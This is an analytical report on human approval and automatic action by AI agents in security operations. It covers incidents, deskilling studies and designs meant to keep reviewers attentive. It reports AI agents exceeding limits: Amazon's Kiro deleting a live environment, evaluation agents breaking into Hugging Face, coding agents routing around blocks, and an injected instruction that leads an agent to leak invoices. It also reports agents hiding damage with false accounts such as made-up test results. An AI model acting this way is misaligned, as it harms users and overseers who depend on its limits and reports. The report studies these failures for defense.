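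The closest measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

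If routine use of AI caused this, experienced professionals lost a noticeable part of their unaided performance within months. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop. The centers carried out 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That could be due to chance, or to a change in the workload or the mix of patients. The study also could not show whether doctors had lost an ability or only become less attentive when the AI was off, or whether their performance would recover.

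No comparable data appear to exist for incident responders. The laboratory studies and trials described earlier show that people make worse decisions when an AI misleads them, which is a different effect from making worse decisions once the AI is gone. Responders may also lose skill differently from doctors. The doctors still performed every examination by hand and had help only in spotting growths, so they got more practice than an on-call engineer whose agent handles the whole investigation.

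Operators could fairly easily measure how well their staff work without AI, because AI systems sometimes go down. During maintenance periods for the university's assistant, three of its main users asked when it would be back, and one said near the end of the study that they no longer worked tickets without it. The university could have used those periods to compare the analysts' unaided speed and accuracy with their performance before the assistant arrived. The need for such data is more pressing at Anthropic, because Palcuie's team has to repair Claude when Claude is unavailable to help.

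## Incidents where waiting or automatic action did the harm

Operators choose which successes to publish, but large failures tend to become public anyway. Customers notice when a service stops or a thief uses their card numbers, and the company usually has to explain what happened. In some of the cases below, damage spread while people waited or overlooked a warning, and in others software acted immediately and made things worse.

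### How fast intruders spread

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move onto another system, an interval it calls breakout time. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

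In the payroll clerk's case, the thief logged in at 2:00 and the analyst approved containment at 2:25. The average intruder takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so the approval would have come four minutes before that. But a few slow intrusions can pull an average up, so more than half of intruders may be faster. An intruder who began copying mail after four minutes would have started at 2:04, just as the AI made its proposal. One who needed 27 seconds to reach a second machine would have done so before the first alert at 2:01. Acting without approval therefore makes the most difference against intruders who need between about 4 and 25 minutes. Against faster ones, an organization depends on measures already in place before the login, such as requiring a second proof of identity.

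CrowdStrike uses these figures to argue that security teams must be faster than their attackers, which is also an argument for buying its products. Its announcement doesn't include a median or the number of intrusions. The figures also predate the AI-run attacks of autumn 2026.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses those attacks. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency has seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks." Developers wrote these programs to test an organization's defenses, and attackers now run them on cheap open models. The programs work faster than a human attacker without such tools, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little. The weaknesses they exploit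 are not new, and the agency believes that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. That supports Hutchins's view that organizations should spend first on prevention.

For now, the frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect. This should make automatic containment safer, because software is less likely to isolate a healthy machine when real attacks are obvious. Yet David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not mature enough to rely on. An organization could accept the agency's evidence on speed and still not let its AI agent contain attacks, for example by using fixed rules to block the noisiest activity.

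AI also allows many attackers to work at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If each of the 700 agents set off just one approval request and each review took five minutes, a single analyst would need about 58 hours to answer them all. A defender would do better to look for one action that stops every agent, such as canceling a password they all use. A person or a capable agent has to find that action, but carrying it out takes only one approval.

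### Target's disabled deletion

The breach of the US retailer Target in late 2013, in which thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers, is a well-known case of harm from waiting. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in March 2014 that Target had begun installing a detection tool from FireEye about six months before the breach. On November 30 the tool raised an alert as the thieves loaded the software that would send the card numbers out. Target's monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Target removed the malware only in mid-December, after federal officials had contacted the company.

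The tool could delete malware automatically, but two people who audited it after the breach told the magazine that Target's security team had turned that function off. Target later said its team had looked at the activity and judged that it did not need immediate follow-up. So a person reviewed the evidence, at least briefly, and made an omission error despite a correct warning.

Turning off automatic deletion was an ordinary decision, since security teams usually want to make the final choice themselves, as a security chief at another company told the magazine. Turning it off left Target with an approval gate that had no deadline, so an unanswered request had the same effect as a refusal. A gate can avoid this by escalating to a second person after a few minutes, or by running a reversible action if nobody answers.

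Automatic deletion might not have prevented the theft, because the thieves were already inside Target's network and could have tried again with a different program. It would at least have delayed them, and a second attempt might have drawn more attention.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Automatic action caused a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on October 19 and 20, 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the network addresses of the machines behind it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software updates them as machines fail or are added.

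One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere. By the time the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia, its check was out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second Enactor had finished and was deleting old plans, including the one that had just come back into use. The deletion removed every network address from DynamoDB's record. It also kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

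An approval gate would probably not have prevented this. Nobody could approve every change to so many records, and applying a plan and deleting an old one were both routine steps. The flaw was that the Enactor checked its plan and then acted on it later, without checking again. Approval gates have the same weakness. An analyst who approves an action at 2:25 relies on evidence that the AI gathered by 2:04. If another responder has since reset the account and returned it to the clerk, the approved action will lock the clerk out. The software that carries out the action can guard against this by repeating the check immediately before it acts.

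The outage continued after the repair. Software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. When the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts expired before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted selected machines. Customers could then launch new virtual servers again, but some started without a working network connection because another system had a backlog.

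AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers, regularly test each server's health and stop using any that fail. New servers whose network settings had not arrived yet began to fail these tests, even when the servers themselves were sound. The results alternated between pass and fail, so servers repeatedly left and rejoined the service. This overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which redirects traffic away from an entire group of data centers. The failover removed healthy capacity, leaving some customers' applications with too little to handle their traffic.

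| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Automation empties DynamoDB's DNS record |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the server-management software |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the failing health tests |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for the load balancers |
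| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch it back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main disruptions ends |

Switching off the failover let all the healthy machines return and ended the connection errors. Engineers took that step 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first detection. It may have been difficult partly because failover is normally the right response to failed health tests, and switching it off leaves customers exposed if a data center really does fail. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

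AWS plans to keep both kinds of automation but add limits, including a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health tests fail. Like the limit on how many laptops an agent may isolate in an hour, the cap restricts the software without needing a person to be available. It would also work if the software were right about each machine but wrong to remove so many.

In a less prominent failure, AWS's support site moved to another region as designed but shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The site could bypass the system that holds account details if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid data instead, which did not trigger the bypass. An AI agent that depends on other tools needs protection against invalid responses as well as missing ones.

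According to AWS's account, no language model was involved in the outage. The programs followed fixed rules, and AWS's engineers could work out afterward exactly what had happened. The outage is therefore evidence about fast automatic action in general. An AI agent in charge of the failover might have noticed that the failing servers were all new, or it might have interpreted the test results the same way the software did and removed the same machines.

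### An AI agent and a deleted environment

An AI agent did take part in a much smaller AWS interruption two months later, in mid-December. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. The agent decided to delete the system's environment and recreate it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

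Amazon disputed the report. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon said the interruption was limited to one region and to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

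The two accounts disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But an engineer fixing a small problem in a live service seldom starts by deleting it, so the agent may have made a dangerous permission more likely to cause damage. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a person back into the process. The Kiro agent that Somarouthu describes had read-only accounts, so it could have recommended the same deletion but not carried it out.

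### Patches in a hurry

People were in charge during several outages in November 2026, and haste seems to have contributed to some of them. AI models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and companies were hurrying to install the fixes. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who linked botched patches to outages at US banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week.

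The evidence is weaker for other failures around the same time. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes each one. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, which Microsoft attributed to two software bugs, one of them three months old. A router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to more than 12,000 canceled flights. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the week's disruptions to companies patching on a "much larger scale" than before, but the explanations for the Microsoft and FAA failures don't mention a patch. Even for the NSA and the banks, the link comes from officials and reports of what Congress heard, and no technical account like AWS's has appeared.

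If the officials are right, the patching cases are failures of human approval under pressure. Forlini cites a report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by an Anthropic model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Shah does not appear to have had inside knowledge of the outages, but people in the approval trials faced the same problem when a request showed a command without its consequences. Adding reviewers would not help much if they all lacked this information.

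Waiting to test each patch also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw it fixes. CrowdStrike reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of the public release of code showing how. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot fully test every update in the time available. Steinhauer regards some disruption as a necessary phase and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. The comparison fits planned downtime, but an unplanned failure at a bank is closer to a repair crew damaging the bridge while traffic is still on it. Installing a patch on a few machines first would limit the damage from a faulty patch and delay protection only for the remaining machines.

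### File damage by AI agents

Most mistakes by AI agents are too small to make the news. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without a demonstrated effect.

User review played a part in 105 reports, model errors in 168, and failings in the software that carries out the model's commands in 218. Many reports had several causes. The software often blocked one route to a file but left another open. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could do so with an ordinary system command. Such a gap makes an approval gate less useful, because the user may never be asked to approve the action that does the damage.

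Only 31 of the 105 reports, those with uninformative approval requests, describe failures of human approval itself. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, so the failures came from the AI acting without human approval. A few reports belong to both groups. Citing all 105 as evidence that human approval fails would therefore overstate the case.

The study has a clearer lesson for after-the-fact review, which works only if someone notices the damage and can undo it. Among the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could determine the outcome, 40% caused permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68%, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would probably miss the damage in such cases. A SOC would need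 a record of what the agent changed, kept by a system that the agent cannot edit.

Permissions that users grant for one task can also outlast it. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An analyst who, during a major attack, lets an AI disable accounts without asking could create the same risk by forgetting to withdraw the permission afterward.

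### Why these cases cannot give rates

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many times an agent acted and how many times it did damage. Public reports include only some of the damage and don't show how often agents acted. The file study has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but if people had run ten times as many sessions with Claude Code as with Copilot, its rate of reported harm would be about a third of Copilot's. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, so products whose users report problems there will appear more often. The study also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which removes some of the errors that a second reviewer might have caught.

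Comparing approval with automatic action is harder still because failures caused by automation are easier to see. The operator can usually trace an automated outage to a program and a time, but when an analyst approves containment too late, people blame the intruder, and the delay may never appear in the public account. Target's delay became known only because journalists found people willing to discuss the settings of one tool.

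Successes are even less visible, because nobody publishes a report when a reviewer refuses to disconnect a healthy server or an AI isolates a laptop before an attacker gets any further. AWS's automation had presumably made a vast number of correct DNS changes before October 2025, and approving each one by hand might have caused more outages through delays and typos. To learn which design does less harm, an organization would have to record all proposed actions, including those reviewers refused, and compare similar incidents under each design.

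Individual incidents are useful for finding failures that an average would hide. In its account, AWS identifies an out-of-date check and a failover with no limit. Any operator can look for both in its own systems without knowing how common they are.

### Agents as first responders

Two writers on software operations drew opposite conclusions in August 2026 about who should answer an alert first. Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies have designed on-call work around the scarcity of human attention. To avoid waking engineers, teams set their alerts to ignore small changes, such as a slightly longer queue than usual, and then discover the problem when it has grown. An AI agent could examine thousands of such signals cheaply. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, wants agents to respond first, close false alarms with an explanation, repair what they can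 and page an engineer only for something new.

The proposal keeps more human approval than its title suggests. Many of Tane's investigations would end with a proposed code change and the evidence for it, and an engineer would approve or reject the change. This approval gate has the usual problem that the engineer must judge the result of an investigation they took no part in. Other repairs would run automatically.

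Tane suggests a two-week trial in which a team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access, and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. The team counts how often an engineer concluded something that the agent had not. This is an easy and safe way to start, but the count would probably overstate the agent's accuracy. Engineers who have already read the agent's conclusion are more likely to agree with it, as the specialists in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment did. An alert that everyone ignores is also probably false nearly every time, so a program that always answered "nothing is wrong" would score well. A fairer trial would hide the agent's findings until the engineer had reached a verdict, and would include past outages with known causes.

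In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will repair many incidents successfully, but worries about complex incidents that an agent can't handle and tries to repair anyway. Each attempt changes the system and may make it worse. The person who takes over must then deal with a fault that was too hard for the agent and also work out what the agent has done. Hochstein can imagine engineers fighting an agent that keeps trying repairs that fail.

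Hochstein bases this prediction on an argument about complexity. A system that controls many different situations has to be complex, which is why AI agents might succeed where fixed scripts fail. But complex systems are harder for people to understand, and that matters most when the control system is contributing to the incident. Hochstein expects more capable models to make this worse, because their behavior will become more complex without becoming more human. Hochstein cites the break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that would seem unreasonable in a colleague. Those agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so they may not show how an agent whose job is to keep a service running would behave. Still, an agent told to restore a service quickly might switch off a security check that is preventing it from doing so.

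Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when it can't handle an incident. Tane's design depends on this ability because the agent decides when to page someone. In the file study, most of the agents whose reactions were known did not recognize the harm they had done, which gives some reason to doubt that agents can make this judgment. But the study includes only cases that went wrong or could have, so it leaves out agents that stopped in time and asked for help.

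The AWS outage partly resembles Hochstein's scenario, although it involved no AI agent. Automation acted on misleading signals, and engineers had to separate its effects from the original fault before they could decide to switch it off. They could rely on the failover software to follow known rules and to stay off once disabled. An agent that tries another method when one is blocked, as some coding agents do after a refusal, would be harder to stop.

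An operator can reduce the risk without settling the dispute. Tane's agent could page an engineer after its first failed repair instead of continuing until it finds nothing else to try, and it could lose permission to make changes as soon as the engineer joins. Azure's network agents already have automatic rollback and circuit breakers for similar reasons. Limiting the agent to one attempt would prevent some repairs that would have worked on the second try, but the engineer would arrive while the system was still close to its original state.

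## Approval designs meant to keep reviewers attentive

Testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands as approval requests accumulated. Designers have tried to prevent this by sending reviewers fewer requests, changing what each request shows, and giving them a reason to keep checking. Most tests of these ideas used volunteers or online workers instead of security analysts, and one used no people.

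### Fewer requests

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. Users can avoid the requests by choosing "always allow," but each time they do, the agent gains permissions that nothing later narrows. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt users often or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

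Teams can instead decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or refer it to a reviewer, depending on how much it could disrupt and how quickly someone could undo it. For example, the rules might let the AI isolate one laptop immediately, require approval before it shuts down a payroll server, and forbid it from deleting backups.

The five-level scale from Mohsin and colleagues and the framework in Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) both organize such rules for security teams. Both adapt a scale designed for self-driving cars.

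| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Zeltser | The clerk's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Manual | Analyst investigates and isolates it by hand |
| 1 | AI-assisted | Advisory | AI recommends isolation; analyst carries it out |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Supervised | AI isolates it once an analyst approves |
| 3 | Conditionally autonomous | Conditional | AI isolates it within set limits; analyst handles exceptions |
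| 4 | Fully autonomous | Independent | AI isolates it; analyst audits later |

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy, A, a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ<sub>1</sub>C + λ<sub>2</sub>R)(1 − T)

Here C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. If both weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.8, even the riskiest and most complex task gets an A of 0.8. The paper assigns that value to Level 3, where the AI isolates machines by itself. With complete trust, A is 1 whatever the risk. The formula therefore sets no firm limit on actions with a large blast radius, although the paper's examples are more cautious. In one, a Level 2 system waits for confirmation before isolating a critical server.

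Zeltser sets a level of authority for each kind of action (Read, Write, Send, Spend or Delete) instead of for the whole agent. An action is a Write if the AI can undo every change it makes in the same system, and a Delete if there is any change it cannot undo. Isolating a laptop is a Write because the AI can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program is a Delete because it erases the program's memory, which may hold the only evidence of the attack. An action needs approval if nobody could reverse it before the damage spreads. In a summary for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser calls the step from Level 2 to Level 3 the biggest jump in authority because Level 3 is the first at which the AI can act without approval.

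The matrix has one row for each type of work. A row for the payroll clerk's case might contain these invented entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Suspected account theft, started by a login alert |
| Autonomy by kind of action | Read: Level 4. Write: Level 3, for one ordinary account and one laptop per incident. Send: Level 2, for messages to the clerk. Delete: Level 2, for removing the password-stealing program |
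| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | On-call analyst approves action on any server, any administrator's account, or any account that runs scheduled jobs |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | AI locks out a clerk who is traveling; help desk can restore access within minutes |
| Reevaluation and expiration | Two wrong lockouts in a quarter return Write to Level 2; a new AI model reopens the row; expires after six months |

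Under this row, the AI would disable the clerk's account at 2:04 without waking anyone. If the nightly payroll run used that account, the AI would send the analyst an approval request instead. The limits also protect against planted evidence, because an intruder can write some of the text the AI reads, such as file names. When the AI reads such text, Zeltser recommends requiring approval for disruptive actions or tightening their limits.

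Zeltser's sample row for isolation starts at Level 2 and moves up after three months of accurate isolations, much as Azure's network agents are given more authority based on their track record. The strength of that evidence depends on how many isolations occur in those three months. In the earlier worked example, acting at once was cheaper for the $40,000 action as long as fewer than about 13% of actions were wrong. Twenty-two audited isolations without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below that threshold, but the $400,000 action needed about 200. Three months may therefore be long enough to assess isolation of laptops but far too short for critical servers.

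When a row expires, the AI needs approval for everything it used to do alone, including reading records. Zeltser intends this friction to make the accountable person renew the row promptly. But almost all of an investigation is reading, so a row that lapsed during an attack could leave the analyst with an overwhelming number of requests. A team could reduce this risk by having rows expire on weekday mornings.

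Neither framework is evidence of better outcomes. Zeltser's levels and triggers are based on professional judgment. Mohsin and colleagues tried an AI assistant in simulated attacks on a port, and report that average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes and the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. They describe no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the assistant itself or from the analysts gaining practice, and it is weak evidence that the levels help.

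### Rules that users write themselves

Yan's trial, described earlier, also tested rules set in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same 18 actions as the participants who had to approve each one.

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60% for people who approved every action. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). "Allow" rules explain little of this difference, because they let through only 15 of the 148 actions that ran despite going beyond the task. Participants approved the other 133 when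 asked.

Participants who wrote rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, against 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the trial did not test for that. Assignment was also not fully random, since Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but including the time spent writing them, they reduced the total time by only about 13 seconds out of 142, which could be due to chance.

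Part of the difficulty is that a rule about spending covers both a ride the user requested and a lounge pass nobody asked for, so setting it to "never" would block the ride, while "allow" would let the agent buy the pass. A SOC can write narrower rules, such as one that forbids isolating the patient-record server. Firm rules worked in the trial when people used them, and the 16 "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without requiring anyone's attention.

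The software also has to recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan separately tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences. In simulations of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. A SOC that wants to forbid an action would do better to withhold the permission from the agent's account.

### Consequences instead of commands

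A request for approval can look harmless when the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

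The researchers built a request screen that quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect of the steps so far. In the example, this description shows that the file contains full invoice records and would go to the auditor. The description comes from a separate monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and does not use the agent's own account.

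Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the screen, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

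Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After adjustment, organizing those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement didn't help with dangers that passed through several intermediate files, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

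Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had much more reason to look for trouble than an analyst would. They also became more likely to refuse safe requests. If the refusal rates carried over to the $400,000 action in the worked example, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would roughly double the net benefit of the approval step, from about $3,300 to $6,700 per proposal. For the $40,000 action, the same change would increase the step's net loss, because refusing more correct actions would cost more than catching more errors would save. Better requests are therefore most useful for the few actions that a team has good reason to keep subject to approval.

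In the clerk's case, the request could state that the account runs tonight's payroll and that disabling it will stop the payments. An analyst who had checked only the evidence of theft would then also see the effect of disabling the account. The request could include this warning only if someone had recorded that the payroll uses the account. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer could see a screen that looks complete and be wrongly reassured.

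### Confidence matched to the cost of errors

Security tools often show how confident the AI is that an alert is an attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that such a number misleads analysts unless it is tied to the cost of being wrong. Escalating an alert is worthwhile when the chance of an attack times the cost of missing one exceeds the chance of a false alarm times its cost. That gives a threshold of

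t = C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

where C<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. Yet an analyst who reads "10% likely to be malicious" would probably close it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network records, using simulated analysts who followed fixed rules. With the stronger of two detection models, an analyst who escalated at 50% confidence missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. An analyst who used corrected probabilities and the 9% threshold missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. With the weaker model, the same change reduced missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 and increased false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396.

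These results don't measure how people respond to the display, because the simulated analysts always obeyed it. Software could apply the same threshold without showing anyone a number. The proposed safeguard of escalating highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold has no effect here, because an alert counts as highly uncertain only between 45% and 55%, which is far above the 9% threshold. The paper includes a plan for a trial with 40 people but no results from one.

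### Thinking before the answer appears

Another approach makes people think about a case before they see the AI's answer, or at least before they can accept it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, known as cognitive forcing. Online workers viewed pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. They got suggestions from a simulated AI that identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

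The results cover 199 people. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once (d = 0.36, where d is the difference in averages divided by the usual spread of scores). Participants in the forcing designs also chose the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8% (d = 0.66). But people working without the AI chose it 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong picks. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting.

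Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Since participants did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. If both changes carried over to the $400,000 action, catching more errors would save about $3,200 per proposal. Refusing more correct actions would cost about $2,300 and the 30-second wait about $100, leaving a small gain.

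Analysts who must decide before seeing the AI's verdict can take far longer than 30 seconds. Those at the university SOC estimated that a ticket took them 8 to 30 minutes without the assistant, which is too long when an intruder is already reading mail. A SOC could instead let the AI collect the login records and hide only its verdict until the analyst has entered their own.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people accept an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. It lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped. However, 20 of the studies used novices, and an experienced analyst may already form an opinion before reading the AI's.

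### When explanations help

An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes a wrong answer easier to detect, but can increase it if it only makes the answer more persuasive. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance unless they reduced the effort of checking. People also weigh that effort against the value of being right. Raees and Papangelis describe people as less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

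Suppose the agent tells the analyst that the login must be malicious because the clerk is not traveling. This explanation sounds convincing, but the analyst still has just as much to check. If the agent searched the wrong person's calendar, a link to the search showing the name and dates it used would let the analyst notice the mistake within seconds.

Many common explanations don't make checking easier in this way. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, listing the features behind a prediction, showing similar examples and displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Hossain and colleagues cite an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's work more quickly but also raised their false confidence. The meal experiment can't show whether explanations caused over-reliance, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw an explanation.

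### Practice with failures

People may monitor an AI more closely if they have seen it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people learned to run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses relied less on the alarms afterward and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

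Skitka's training, which explained automation errors to students, showed the opposite pattern and reduced only commission errors. People may learn to guard against the particular failure they have practiced or studied. If so, a SOC would need to train analysts on both attacks that the AI closed and harmless logins that it proposed to contain. The evidence is thin, since an experiment with 24 people can reliably detect only large effects. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded from their wider review that training does not prevent automation bias.

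It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Failures affected people more strongly than trouble-free experience did. This favors training analysts with real failures over warning them, but an analyst may then work for a year without seeing another failure.

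### Planted tests

Airport screening software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterward that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they otherwise would, and managers can measure how many test images each screener catches. A SOC could similarly send analysts an occasional request to disable an account that is plainly in normal use, and block the action if they approve it.

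Adding roughly four wrong requests as tests to every hundred real ones would raise the error rate from 1% to 5%. In Lijo's model of a worker checking an AI's drafts, that increase raises the catch rate from about 15% to 83%. Applying this result to planted tests assumes that reviewers can't recognize them and care as much about missing one as about missing a real mistake. No trial of planted tests in a working SOC appears to exist.

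Tests with planted errors add about 4% to the number of reviews, but a team should suspend them during an attack and avoid waking people for them. Measuring one analyst's catch rate also takes many tests. If an analyst catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 36% to 64%.

### Audits of closed alerts

Planted tests measure the reviewer but can't show which real attacks the AI has missed. To find those, someone has to reopen some of the alerts the AI closed. In one row of Zeltser's sample matrix, a person does this weekly with bug reports that the AI closed as duplicates.

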